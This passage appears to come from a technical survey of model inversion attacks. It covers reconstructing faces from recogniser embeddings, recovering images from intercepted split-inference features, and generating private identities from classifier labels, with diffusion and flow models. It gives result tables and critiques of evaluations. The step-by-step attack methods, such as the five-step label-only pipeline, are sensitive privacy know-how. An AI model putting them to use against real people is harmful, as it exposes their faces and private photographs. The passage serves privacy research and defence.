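A correct face in a different pose would have a poor PSNR, so these studies use face recognisers to check whether the reconstruction shows the right person. Kansy and colleagues used standard collections of photo pairs, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. They replaced one photo in each same-person pair with its reconstruction, then measured how often a recogniser classified the pairs correctly. Because they left the different-person pairs unchanged, an attack that never recovered the right identity would still score about 50%.

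The table gives the results for LFW, a collection of photographs from the internet, and AgeDB-30, whose pairs show people at different ages.

| Image in the pair | LFW, by ArcFace | LFW, by FaceNet | AgeDB-30, by ArcFace | AgeDB-30, by FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 99.83% | 99.65% | 98.23% | 91.33% |
| Reconstruction from FaceNet embedding | 97.65% | 98.98% | 88.22% | 88.00% |
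| Reconstruction from InsightFace embedding | 99.20% | 96.02% | 94.53% | 79.15% |

The measured quality of the reconstructions depends on which recogniser evaluates them. On AgeDB-30, reconstructions from embeddings by InsightFace, which is closely related to ArcFace, fall 3.7 percentage points short of real photographs when evaluated with ArcFace, but 12.2 points short with FaceNet. For reconstructions from FaceNet embeddings, the gap is 10.0 points with ArcFace and 3.3 with FaceNet. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) raises the same problem for InstantID, another identity-conditioned generator, where an evaluation with the recogniser that steered the generator partly reuses the same representation.

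### Reusing a pretrained face generator

In *Arc2Face*, Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024) argue that FFHQ contains too few people for a model to learn to reproduce an arbitrary face. They trained the same small diffusion model separately on FFHQ and on about 4 million images of 200,000 people, and the version trained on the larger dataset preserved identity much better.

Arc2Face is a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model. It replaces one word of a fixed sentence with an ArcFace embedding, and the text encoder, retrained for this purpose, converts the sentence into the form of conditioning that Stable Diffusion normally uses. The main training set contained about 21 million images of a million people. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues had enlarged these images from small photographs with a GAN, so the GAN generated some of the fine detail that Arc2Face learned from.

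For 500 synthetic faces outside the training set, the average ArcFace similarity between input and output was 0.74. The average similarity between an output and its closest training image was 0.37, so the model was not simply returning memorised faces.

Arc2Face accepts embeddings from only one recogniser. In *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) removed this restriction with a single linear layer that converts the target recogniser's embeddings into the kind Arc2Face accepts. They fitted the layer on public photographs that they had run through both recognisers. The linear conversion works well, presumably because both recognisers have learned to separate faces by similar characteristics.

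Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the recogniser accepted the reconstruction at a threshold that lets through one impostor in a thousand. Against ArcFace, the attack succeeded 95.71% of the time on LFW and 86.42% on AgeDB, compared with 90.67% and 58.07% for a convolutional inverse network that produces unrealistic, low-resolution faces. With only 500 photographs to fit the matrix, the new attack still reached 89.30% on LFW. When they submitted the reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings to five other recognisers, success rates ranged from 52.54% to 92.40%. The lowest rate was for RepVGG, which accepts only 58.07% of genuine pairs of real photographs at that threshold.

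In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) use a small nonlinear network for the conversion and another pretrained diffusion model, IPA-FaceID, as the generator. They generated five images per embedding and tested them on four other recognisers, with a looser threshold that accepts one impostor in a hundred. For a target called IRSE50, the average success rate was 83.7%, compared with 77.9% for a search over StyleGAN's codes and 7.5% for IPA-FaceID without the conversion. The rates for individual recognisers ranged from 65.7% to 99.2%. On low-resolution photographs, the StyleGAN search did slightly better, with 65.0% against 63.3%.

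Han and colleagues also deleted half of the values in each embedding and still recovered the general structure of the face. With less than 30% of the values left, the images had noticeable artefacts.

A strong generator can't supply an identity that the embedding doesn't contain. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) compares four kinds of attack, including DiffMI (Wang and colleagues' per-image search). When the embeddings came from the face recognisers ArcFace and AdaFace, other recognisers matched 67% to 100% of the reconstructions to the right person, depending on the attack. When they came from general image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, the rate was close to zero with DiffMI and in the low single digits with the other attacks. A better attack might do more with these embeddings, but current ones need embeddings designed to identify faces.

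### What the embedding leaves out

A face recogniser has to ignore most of what varies between photographs of one person, including pose, expression, lighting and background, to give them similar embeddings. A diffusion model still has to generate these details, and in ID3PM they depend largely on the random starting noise. If an attacker generates several reconstructions from one embedding, the person may face left in one and right in another, although the private photograph had only one pose.

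The separation is imperfect. Kansy and colleagues found that some recognisers also encode pose and other details unrelated to identity, so a reconstruction may get part of the pose right. Details that do belong to the person can also be wrong. Kansy and colleagues note that their 64 × 64 images can't show moles, which the embedding may not encode anyway. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues show reconstructions that recognisers accept even though the apparent age, and in some cases the ethnicity, is wrong.

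An attacker can choose the missing details instead of leaving them to chance. Kansy and colleagues trained a version of ID3PM with a second input for attributes such as pose. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues used a ControlNet to copy a pose and expression from another photograph. Han and colleagues gave IPA-FaceID the prompt "front portrait of a person" for every embedding, so its faces look towards the camera regardless of the pose in the private photograph.

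## Flow matching from a predicted starting point

A diffusion model that starts from pure noise uses its early sampling steps to form the rough layout of the image, which an ordinary inverse network can estimate in one pass. Several attacks on split inference therefore predict a rough latent from the features and refine it with a pretrained generator.

### A starting latent for a frozen diffusion model

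*Unlocking Visual Secrets* presents an attack built on a diffusion model much like Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on 385 million licensed images. The model normally turns a 64 × 64 × 4 array of Gaussian noise into a picture. In the black-box form of the attack, a U-Net instead predicts this array from the features. To train the U-Net, the attacker runs each predicted array through all 20 sampling steps and decodes the result. The loss is the squared error between the decoded image and the true image, plus a total-variation penalty. Only the U-Net's weights change, and the diffusion model never receives the features.

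The diffusion model takes noise as input, so the attack rescales every predicted array to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An array can meet this requirement without resembling random noise, for example if its top half is all 1s and its bottom half is all −1s. As with P2I's fixed StyleGAN, the generator can make a wrong prediction look convincing but can't correct it.

The white-box form drops the U-Net and searches for the array separately for each photograph. In each of 1,500 iterations, it generates an image, passes it through the device's layers, compares the features with the intercepted ones and backpropagates through all 20 sampling steps. DRAG avoids most of that work by estimating the clean image in a single step at each iteration.

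The researchers compared the black-box form with two simpler inverse networks of the same size. DO predicts pixels directly, while DB predicts a latent and passes it through the diffusion model's decoder without any sampling steps. At layer 36 of ResNet-50, the SSIM was 0.07 for DO, 0.43 for DB, 0.67 for the full black-box attack and 0.88 for the white-box form.

These gaps probably overstate what diffusion contributes, because the simpler networks seem to have trained badly. On the output of CLIP's image encoder, DO scored a PSNR of 2.62 decibels. A uniform mid-grey image always scores at least 6.02, since no pixel can be off by more than half the range, and a network that minimises squared error should easily beat that. The paper's PSNR formula lacks the usual squares, so its values may not be comparable with other papers'. But even with absolute errors in place of squared ones, mid-grey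 would score at least 3.01, which is still higher than DO's score.

### Prompts and video frames

The attack failed on still deeper features, with an SSIM of 0.03 for the white-box form at ResNet-50's layer 48. The researchers then chose 30 photographs with plain backgrounds and gave the diffusion model a short description of each private image ("blue sky", "a piece of grassland" or "snow"). They also added a loss term that keeps the starting array closer to Gaussian noise. The SSIM rose to 0.54 in the white-box form and from 0.03 to 0.50 in the black-box form.

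The attacker supplies the prompt rather than deriving it from the features. If a photograph is mostly sky, the prompt "blue sky" alone might produce a fairly similar picture. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* shows images generated from the prompts alone but gives no scores for them, so the results don't separate what the attacker already knew from what the features revealed.

A prompt can also lead the model to draw the wrong thing. For a photograph of a yellow pickup truck by a road, a prompt describing the truck did not improve the reconstruction, apparently because the model drew a truck with the wrong shape, texture and position. The researchers suggest trying several descriptions and keeping the best result. Without the original image, an attacker would have to pick the result whose features best match the intercepted ones.

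*What Your Features Reveal* criticises the attack for relying on precise prompts. This criticism applies only to the prompted experiments, since the main tests used no text.

Video gives the attacker more evidence, because each frame produces its own features. The white-box version reconstructs four consecutive frames together and penalises differences between their starting arrays. On ten clips with frames half a second apart, this penalty raised the PSNR by an average of 7.3 decibels and the SSIM by 0.39. The black-box version adds a layer that mixes the features of the four frames before the U-Net processes them. For ResNet-50, the gain was 4.0 decibels according to the main text and 3.6 according to the appendix.

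### FIA-Flow

FIA-Flow, the attack in *What Your Features Reveal*, starts from an estimate of the private image's own latent instead of an array that has to pass for noise. It works in three stages:

1. **Alignment.** A network converts the features y into a rough latent z₀. It first unfolds the channels into a finer grid, so that 2,048 values at each of 7 × 7 positions could become 512 values at each of 14 × 14. An encoder and decoder with self-attention then combine information from several scales. Training minimises the squared error between z₀ and the true latent z₁, plus the absolute pixel error after decoding.
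2. **Refinement.** With the alignment network frozen, a velocity network learns to move along the straight line zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁. It starts from Stable Diffusion 2.1's weights, and training adjusts only small added matrices. The loss combines the usual flow-matching error with LPIPS and absolute pixel error on the decoded image.
3. **Reconstruction.** The attack takes one step, ẑ₁ = z₀ + v(z₀, 0), and decodes ẑ₁.

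There is no random noise, so the attack returns one fixed image for each set of features.

A single step would normally bring back the blur. At t = 0 the velocity network has only z₀ to work from, and the flow-matching loss is lowest when it predicts the average of z₁ − z₀ over all images with that starting point, so a full step leads to the average latent. The sharpness must therefore come mainly from the perceptual loss, which makes one-step FIA-Flow more like Dosovitskiy and Brox's improved inverse network than like a sampler. An experiment by Perera and colleagues supports this. After one step, their flow model, trained without a perceptual loss, had a PSNR of 21.87 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.421. FIA-Flow had almost the same PSNR (21.86) but an LPIPS of 0.201.

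The supplement to *What Your Features Reveal* argues that one step is accurate if z₀ is close to z₁. Its derivation shows that the error in the final latent equals the error in the predicted velocity, but this is true of one step along any straight path, whatever its length. The argument therefore depends on short paths being easy to learn. With deep features, z₀ is far from z₁, so the argument gives little reason to expect one step to be accurate.

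The table shows how refinement changes the results at the third block in each of ResNet-50's four stages. Recognition is the share of 1,000 reconstructions for which a ResNet-50 classifier predicts the original photograph's correct label.

| Split point | PSNR, aligned → refined | LPIPS, aligned → refined | Recognition, aligned → refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 29.86 → 30.01 | 0.157 → 0.100 | 64.3% → 71.3% |
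| Stage 2 | 29.59 → 29.65 | 0.173 → 0.105 | 63.8% → 71.0% |
| Stage 3 | 26.36 → 26.29 | 0.349 → 0.161 | 32.0% → 69.8% |
| Stage 4 | 20.36 → 20.31 | 0.643 → 0.397 | 4.4% → 36.8% |

At the deepest stage, refinement left the pixel error almost unchanged but raised recognition more than eightfold. The velocity network receives only z₀, so it can't recover information about the photograph that the alignment network lost. But it can replace blur with plausible texture, which may help a classifier trained on sharp photographs recognise an object whose shape and colour were already present.

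### Who recognises the images

The recognition test may be flawed because the scoring classifier and the network under attack are both ResNet-50s. *What Your Features Reveal* cites the same source for both and doesn't state whether they share weights. If they do, a reconstruction could score well by reproducing patterns that only this network responds to. The results for a per-image search that used an untrained network as its prior make this a reasonable concern. The classifier recognised 27.3% of the search's stage 4 reconstructions, even though their PSNR (13.60 decibels) and LPIPS (0.711) were both worse than those of the aligned images.

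Shared weights can't explain the whole gain from refinement, though. FIA-Flow doesn't use the target model's gradients, and recognition also rose when the features came from other networks: from 5.7% to 28.8% for AlexNet, from 4.1% to 23.6% for the object detector YOLO11n and from 9.2% to 42.8% for DINOv2. The 36.8% for ResNet-50 may be somewhat inflated, but the increase itself is credible.

As another check, two vision-language models each described the original and the reconstruction, then judged whether the descriptions matched. At stage 4, refinement raised the share of matches from 6.3% to 18.0% with GPT-4o-mini and from 35.0% to 66.2% with Qwen2-VL. Refinement helps by both measures, but the two models' scores for the same refined images differ almost fourfold, so neither percentage reliably measures how much an attacker learns.

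The gain also carried over to COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, whose photographs FIA-Flow reconstructed without further training. With stage 4 features, a detector found 23.6% of the objects it had detected in the original photographs in the refined images, and 5.7% in the aligned ones. The detector also has a ResNet-50 backbone, so this test isn't fully independent either.

### The comparison with ordinary diffusion

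The FIA-Flow paper also replaces the flow with ordinary diffusion sampling, using 10, 50 and 200 steps. Recognition at stage 4 stayed between 4.1% and 4.9%. The paper concludes that adding and removing random noise is poorly suited to reconstructing a specific image.

The other measurements in the supplement suggest instead that the diffusion model had a problem with its training or set-up. It seems to have returned its blurry input nearly untouched. Its LPIPS was 0.649 to 0.655, compared with 0.643 for the aligned images before any refinement, and two measures of realism that don't use the original also barely changed. A working diffusion model would have produced sharp pictures, even if they showed the wrong object. DIA and FeatInv, which both start from noise, show that diffusion can reconstruct images from features when the model receives those features at every step.

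### Predicting a distribution of starting points

An attack that starts from a single latent produces only one image, although many may fit the features. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) addresses the same problem in image restoration, where the input is a damaged photograph. Its method, PMRF, predicts the average of all clean images that fit the input, adds Gaussian noise and uses a rectified flow to turn the result into a realistic image. PMRF needs the noise because average images vary in fewer ways than real ones, and a flow without randomness cannot easily map them to the full range of real images. Too much noise would increase the squared error, so PMRF adds only a little.

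Perera and colleagues instead use the features to determine how much noise to add and where. If the features fix the outline of a roof but not the leaves of a tree, the starting latent should vary little around the roof and more around the tree. Their feature uncertainty network (FUN) learns this in two parts.

It first learns a mean latent μ(y) by minimising squared error, like any inverse network. With μ fixed, it then learns a covariance matrix S(y), which describes how the true latents scatter around that mean. Writing r = z₁ − μ(y) for the remaining error, training minimises

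E[½ rᵀS⁻¹r + ½ log det S].

For a single latent value with standard deviation s, this is the average of r²/(2s²) + log s. The first term penalises a spread that is too small for the errors, and the second penalises one that is too large. Suppose r is always 0.5 or −0.5. The loss is 0.61 for s = 0.25, −0.19 for s = 0.5 and 0.13 for s = 1, so the network learns the correct spread, 0.5.

A latent for a 512 × 512 image contains 16,384 values, and a full covariance matrix would have about 134 million distinct entries. FUN predicts a triangular matrix A with S = AAᵀ instead. Most of A's entries are zero. Each latent value can be linked only to values at its own position and at 12 nearby positions, which leaves roughly 800,000 entries to predict. A starting latent is then

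z₀ = μ(y) + A · e,

where e is Gaussian noise.

The links let neighbouring values move together. Suppose there are two values, and A has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.3). Both values then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8. If e is (1, 0), the first value rises by 0.5 and the second by 0.4. This is useful when the position of an edge, such as the edge of a jaw, is uncertain, because moving the edge changes several adjacent values at once. Independent noise would roughen the edge instead of moving it.

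The second network, called feature informed transport or FIT, carries z₀ to a finished latent by flow matching. It also starts from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but its velocity v(zₜ, t; y, s) depends on the features y and on a map s of the standard deviations from FUN. The features enter through layers that change the network's internal values u to

u + γ · u + β,

where a small network computes γ and β from the features separately for each position. Both begin at zero, like a ControlNet's connecting layers. FIT uses only the flow-matching loss, with no LPIPS or pixel term, and reconstructing an image takes 20 network evaluations.

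### Why the velocity also needs the features

FIA-Flow and PMRF use the input to choose the flow's starting point but don't give it to the velocity network, which receives only the current latent and the time. Suppose the features of a cat photograph and those of a dog photograph give overlapping distributions of starting points, and both happen to produce the same z₀. The network then maps both to the same final image, so at least one result is wrong. Flow matching guarantees that the outputs for all photographs together look like real images, but not that each output fits its own features. Giving the features to the velocity network extends the guarantee to each set of features separately.

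In theory, this conditioning is enough by itself, because a perfectly trained network that receives the features could start from pure noise and still produce exact samples from p(x | y). A predicted start helps because real networks are imperfect, and starting closer to the target leaves them less to learn. Perera and colleagues tested both the conditioning and the predicted start on ConvNeXt features.

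| Starting point | How the velocity network receives the features | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | γ and β layers | 19.80 | 0.197 | 5.14 |
| Mean alone | γ and β layers | 21.24 | 0.262 | 11.74 |
| Mean plus one noise level | γ and β layers | 20.87 | 0.175 | 4.46 |
| Mean plus independent noise, predicted per value | γ and β layers | 20.81 | 0.176 | 4.50 |
| Mean plus correlated noise (FUN) | γ and β layers | 20.78 | 0.171 | 4.19 |
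| Mean plus correlated noise (FUN) | ControlNet | 20.73 | 0.179 | 4.55 |
| Mean plus correlated noise (FUN) | Not at all | 20.42 | 0.212 | 5.89 |

Starting from the mean alone gives the highest PSNR but the worst LPIPS and FID. The training paths lead from the mean to every image that fits the features, so their directions average to zero at the start. A perfectly trained network would therefore stay at the mean and return a blurry image. In practice, the network moves a little and only partly sharpens the image.

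Adding noise of one fixed level to the mean brings most of the improvement. Predicting a separate level for each value adds nothing, so knowing where the features are uncertain doesn't help by itself. The correlations help only a little, lowering the LPIPS from 0.175 to 0.171. Removing the features from the velocity network hurts the results more than any change to the noise around the mean, and it also lowers the PSNR. The noise in z₀ hides some of what FUN predicted, and without the features the network can't recover it.

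### The same training for every method

Published attacks use different images, layers and generators, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perera and colleagues therefore rebuilt the main black-box methods and trained them on the same 68,410 ImageNet images. They tested on another 4,474, using features from five networks. ConvNeXt and Swin are image classifiers, DINOv3 was trained on unlabelled images, and SigLIP 2 and PE were trained on images paired with text. Each cell gives the PSNR in decibels, then the LPIPS.

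| Method | ConvNeXt | Swin | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO | 20.85 / 0.648 | 21.23 / 0.638 | 20.02 / 0.678 | 19.15 / 0.674 | 21.13 / 0.637 |
| DB | 20.81 / 0.654 | 21.35 / 0.631 | 20.07 / 0.677 | 19.25 / 0.683 | 21.08 / 0.643 |
| FIA-Align (FIA-Flow's alignment stage alone) | 21.79 / 0.431 | 22.53 / 0.411 | 21.26 / 0.461 | 20.84 / 0.431 | 22.78 / 0.390 |
| FIA-Flow, one step | 21.86 / 0.201 | 22.41 / 0.181 | 21.35 / 0.218 | 21.01 / 0.213 | 22.75 / 0.176 |
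| FeatInv | 15.17 / 0.346 | 16.13 / 0.301 | 15.75 / 0.375 | 14.50 / 0.391 | 16.16 / 0.306 |
| Perera and colleagues | 20.78 / 0.171 | 21.27 / 0.159 | 20.57 / 0.193 | 20.20 / 0.197 | 21.81 / 0.154 |

FIA-Flow or its alignment stage has the best PSNR on every network, while the method with FUN and FIT has the best LPIPS and the lowest FID. On ConvNeXt, its FID is 4.19, compared with 6.44 for one-step FIA-Flow and 106.17 for DO. Its advantage over FIA-Flow shrinks when FIA-Flow takes five steps. The two methods' LPIPS values on SigLIP 2 are then 0.199 and 0.197.

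The new method doesn't lead on every measure. When Perera and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into Swin, FIA-Flow's images gave features closer to the intercepted ones than the new method's did. FeatInv scored highest on all five networks on MUSIQ, which rates an image's quality without comparing it to the original, although its LPIPS values were about twice the new method's.

Starting from noise explains only part of FeatInv's poor pixel accuracy. On ConvNeXt, Perera and colleagues' method scored 19.80 decibels when it started from pure noise, 4.6 decibels higher than FeatInv. Replacing their method's conditioning layers with a ControlNet, which FeatInv also uses, lowered its accuracy by only 0.05 decibels. Other differences must account for most of the gap, and FeatInv was not meant to recover exact pixels.

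DO and DB are the two simpler networks from *Unlocking Visual Secrets*. In that paper, DB far outperformed DO at ResNet-50's middle layer, with an SSIM of 0.79 against 0.54. After shared training, they perform almost equally on all five networks. This is consistent with the suspicion that the original DO network had trained badly, although the layers and target models differ. The new comparison leaves out the full attack, which uses 20 diffusion steps, so the evidence for that attack still comes from the original tests.

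*Unlocking Visual Secrets* also concluded that transformers are harder to invert than convolutional networks. In the shared comparison, however, PE, a transformer, was the easiest to invert, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was the third easiest. Training and the choice of layer probably matter at least as much as the type of network.

### A loss of 1 decibel instead of 3

Perera and colleagues aim to sample from p(x | y). A perfect sample has twice the squared error of the average image, which lowers its score by 3.01 decibels. Their model can also estimate the average image, because one full step from any starting point should land on it. On ConvNeXt, this one-step image scores 21.87 decibels and the finished sample scores 20.78. The difference of 1.09 decibels means the finished sample has 29% more squared error than the one-step image, whereas a perfect sample would have 100% more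 than the average image.

Realism alone doesn't require the full 3 decibels. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, proved that the lowest squared error with perfect perceptual quality is

D* + P*²,

where D* is the error of the average images. P* is the Wasserstein-2 distance between average and real images. To compute it, one pairs the two collections so that the mean squared difference within pairs is as small as possible, then takes the square root. Pairing each average with its own true image gives a mean squared difference of D*, so P*² can't be larger than D* and the error at most doubles.

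In the earlier example with y = x + noise, the averages y/2 have a standard deviation of 0.707 and the private values have a standard deviation of 1. This gives P*² = (1 − 0.707)² ≈ 0.086, and adding D* = 0.5 gives 0.586, the error of the estimate y/√2. PMRF is designed to reach this lower limit. Ohayon and colleagues proved that, without added noise and with a well-behaved flow, PMRF's error can't exceed that of sampling from p(x | y).

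A method that samples correctly from p(x | y) doesn't benefit from this lower limit and should lose the full 3.01 decibels. The smaller loss suggests that the samples vary too little. A reconstruction's error is the error of the average image plus its squared distance from that average. If the one-step image is the true average, this squared distance is 29% of what it should be. The version that starts from pure noise loses 2.07 decibels, even though perfect training would give the same distribution from either starting point. Its samples probably vary more, but they also have worse LPIPS and FID, so some of the extra loss is ordinary error.

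The one-step image may also approximate the true average poorly, because the network predicts the average latent imperfectly and decoding an average latent doesn't give the average image. Both problems lower its score of 21.87 decibels and make the loss look smaller. The autoencoder also adds its own error to both scores. If it caused a quarter of the one-step image's error, doubling only the other three quarters would raise the total by 75%, a loss of 2.4 decibels.

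Averaging several reconstructions of the same photograph would help separate these explanations. The average of five perfect samples has an error of 1.2 · D*, compared with 2 · D* for one sample, so its PSNR would be 2.2 decibels higher. If the samples vary too little, averaging would raise the PSNR by less. Perera and colleagues drew five samples for each photograph, but they averaged the scores, not the images.

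## Diffusion when only class labels or scores are exposed

Intercepted features and embeddings each come from one photograph, so an attack on them can try to recover that photograph, or at least the person as they appeared in it. A class label doesn't correspond to any one photograph. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) gives the example of the label "dog", which fits countless images. In that paper, the attacker trains an inverse network if the target model returns scores, but if it returns only labels, the attacker picks one auxiliary image to represent each class.

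An attack can therefore recover at most a likeness of a class or person from a label. Wen and colleagues note that some researchers don't consider model inversion an ideal data-reconstruction attack for this reason. A better decoder doesn't help if its input is too coarse. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested whether a decoder could reconstruct training images from the brief messages that a label-checking procedure exchanges about them. The decoder returned pictures typical of the class, with an average PSNR of 12.4 decibels. The mean image of the class, which requires only the label, scored 12.6.

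An early diffusion attack on a classifier relied entirely on a separate search for each image. Zheng (2023), in *Targeted Image Reconstruction by Sampling Pre-trained Diffusion Model*, trained a diffusion model on 200 photographs of 20 people and attacked a classifier that recognised those people and 20 others. The search adjusted the starting noise by gradient descent until the classifier assigned the generated face to the intended person. Zheng reports results for two people. A second classifier gave the correct person a confidence of 0.91 for one reconstruction and 0.0000 for the other. Two runs with different learning rates reached about the same loss but produced different images. The diffusion model had learned what faces look like, but not which faces the classifier associates with each person. Later attacks add this information during training.

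### Training on the target model's labels

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unstoppable Attack*, assume that the attacker can submit images and see only the predicted class. Their attack has five steps:

1. Collect auxiliary images of the right kind, such as celebrity photographs cropped to the face.
2. Submit each image to the target model and store the predicted class as its pseudo-label.
3. Train a conditional diffusion model on the images and pseudo-labels. As in ID3PM, the condition (here the label, converted into a vector) joins the noise-level signal, and a tenth of the training examples omit it.
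4. To reconstruct employee 417, start from noise, supply the label 417 and denoise with classifier-free guidance. Repeat with fresh noise to get many candidates, and correct their brightness.
5. Crop and flip each candidate at random many times, submit the results to the target model, and keep the candidates that retain the label most often.

The attack needs no gradients, and it needs no search after training. It gets its information from the labels of the whole auxiliary collection. In the main experiment, the target model recognised 530 people from FaceScrub, so one label carries about nine bits. The attacker collected labels for 195,721 CelebA photographs, which could carry up to 1.8 million bits about the classifier's decision boundaries.

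Liu and colleagues removed the 296 people who appear in both collections. The table compares their results with those of three other generators trained on the same images. "Top five" counts a reconstruction as successful if the evaluation classifier ranks the intended person among the five most likely identities, and LPIPS compares the reconstructions with private photographs.

| Generator | Access | Accuracy | Top five | LPIPS | FID |
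|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | White-box | 30.80% | 58.66% | 0.241 | 102.78 |
| PLG-MI | White-box | 56.19% | 82.94% | 0.233 | 131.26 |
| Yang and colleagues' inverse network | Label only | 4.34% | 13.77% | 0.316 | 242.20 |
| Conditional diffusion | Label only | 56.13% | 84.54% | 0.208 | 109.57 |

The diffusion model matches PLG-MI's generator with much weaker access, but Liu and colleagues did not compare it with the full PLG-MI attack. They left out the attack's search over codes and trained its GAN on all the auxiliary images instead of the best matches for each person. The full attack did much better in Yuan and colleagues' own tests, though on other classifiers.

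Accuracy depended on how many auxiliary images the target model assigned to a person. It reached 68.18% for people with more than 750 such images. It also rose with the quality of the target model, from 56.13% for the original network to 66.6% for VGG16 and 74.8% for a ResNet with 152 layers. A better classifier groups images of strangers by features that better distinguish people, so the diffusion model learns more from its labels.

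Putting the 296 shared people back into the auxiliary data didn't help; accuracy was 54.15%. Each person has about 23 photographs, while the average label covers about 380 images, so their real photographs have little influence on what the model learns for their label. *DiffMI*, which searches a fixed diffusion model for a face that matches an embedding, also gained little when the generator's training data contained the people under attack.

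### Strangers who resemble the target

Like Yang and colleagues' inverse network, the diffusion model learns employee 417's face from strangers the classifier labels as that employee. If it learns their distribution perfectly, it will generate more such strangers. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. A classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 4 will probably label a 7 or a 9 as a 1, so the attacker can learn what a 1 looks like from 7s and 9s. In that test, where the auxiliary images showed only the digits 5 to 9, the diffusion attack reached 76% accuracy and the inverse network 40%.

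For faces, 56% is far above the 0.2% expected from guessing, so the labels transfer information about the private people. But the evaluation classifier must assign every face to one of the 530 people, so a reconstruction of a stranger who resembles the target can count as a success. A useful baseline, which Liu and colleagues don't give, would be the share of auxiliary photographs that the evaluation classifier assigns to their pseudo-label, since those photographs all show someone else. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) shows reconstructions from GAN attacks that evaluation classifiers assign to the target with high confidence although the images lack the person's visible features. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* found that the measured success rate for the same images changes with the evaluation classifier.

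Guidance moves the samples away from the average stranger. With guidance scale s, the sampler follows

∇ log p(xₜ | y) + (s − 1) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ),

where xₜ is the noisy image and y the label. The first term leads to ordinary samples for the label, and the second raises the probability of the label itself. For a clean image and a hard label, p(y | x) is either 0 or 1, so there would be nothing to raise. For a noisy image it lies in between, because several clean images could be underneath. Guidance therefore favours faces well inside the region that the classifier assigns to employee 417, where small changes don't alter the label.

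Raising s from 2 to 5 increased accuracy from 33.89% to 55.00%, while FID worsened from 94.36 to 108.77. At s = 9, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 57.92%, but FID rose to 136.41 and the images looked worse. Liu and colleagues chose s = 5. They also omitted the label for some training examples. Without this step, accuracy was 44.4%, probably because guidance then relies on unlabelled predictions that the network was never trained to make.

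Removing the brightness correction lowers accuracy from 56.13% to 38.32%, a surprisingly large drop. The correction raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 2.3, so a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.20. Liu and colleagues attribute the need for it to training on many different people under one label. That could explain an uncertain identity, but it doesn't obviously explain images that are too pale, since the auxiliary photographs have normal brightness. A flaw in the sampler or in the scaling of pixel values seems at least as likely, and fixing it might improve the attack.

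### Diff-MI

*Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents Diff-MI, an attack that uses the target model's parameters both to train the diffusion model and to refine each image. It combines training-based and optimisation-based inversion and requires white-box access.

As in PLG-MI, the attacker takes the public images that the classifier scores highest for each private person and pseudo-labels them as that person. Unlike labeling each image with its predicted class, this gives every person the same number of images, even someone the classifier rarely predicts. It needs only scores, so an attacker with black-box access could do it too.

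**Pretraining.** A conditional diffusion model learns to denoise the selected images, with the pseudo-labels as its condition.

**Fine-tuning.** The attacker generates a face for a label by running the sampler, passes the face to the target model, and backpropagates the classification loss through both. Adjusting all of the diffusion model's weights this way destroys it, since the classification loss doesn't penalize wrong noise predictions. Li and colleagues therefore adjust only the label vectors and five of the 13 layers in the middle of the U-Net. They chose the five by fine-tuning the whole middle block and keeping the layers whose weights changed most, measured by ‖θ′ − θ‖ / ‖θ‖, where θ and θ′ are a layer's weights before and after fine-tuning.

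**Refinement.** Diff-MI doesn't use the sampler for the final images. It starts from an image x of random noise and changes the pixels directly to minimise

‖e − ê(√aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · e, c, t)‖² + L(x, c).

Here c is the intended person, e is fresh noise and ê is the diffusion model's prediction of it. The first term is small when x resembles the faces the diffusion model has learned for c, because the model can then separate the added noise from the face. If x contains patterns that no such face would have, the model includes them in its noise prediction, which makes the prediction wrong. The search gradually lowers the noise level, so it settles the layout of the face before the details. A short gradient attack on the target model then adjusts the result.

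The second term, L, extends PLG-MI's max-margin loss by comparing the intended person's logit with the 20 highest logits among other people, instead of only the highest. It also pulls the image's features towards the average features of the public images selected for that person. The procedure minimises a loss, so its results aren't samples from p(x | y), even though a diffusion model supplies the prior.

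### More realistic faces, slightly lower accuracy

Li and colleagues attacked classifiers trained to recognize 1,000 people from CelebA and reconstructed five 64 × 64 images for each of 300 of those people. They took public images either from FFHQ or from other people in CelebA. Each cell gives attack accuracy, then FID against the private training images.

| Classifier | Public images | PLG-MI | Diff-MI |
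|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CelebA | 97.47% / 33.27 | 93.47% / 23.82 |
| IR152 | CelebA | 99.67% / 33.16 | 97.40% / 25.77 |
| Face.evoLVe | CelebA | 99.67% / 31.48 | 94.93% / 28.16 |
| VGG16 | FFHQ | 87.07% / 43.55 | 78.07% / 28.82 |
| IR152 | FFHQ | 96.67% / 44.15 | 94.73% / 37.82 |
| Face.evoLVe | FFHQ | 93.13% / 48.45 | 92.60% / 37.73 |

Diff-MI has the better FID in every row, and PLG-MI has the better accuracy. Shifting to FFHQ lowers Diff-MI's accuracy by 15 percentage points on VGG16 but by less than 3 on the other two classifiers.

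Li and colleagues attribute PLG-MI's less realistic faces to latent codes that move away from the generator's prior. In their plots, the codes for one person cluster as the faces become visibly distorted. Diff-MI's diffusion loss penalises such distortions at every step.

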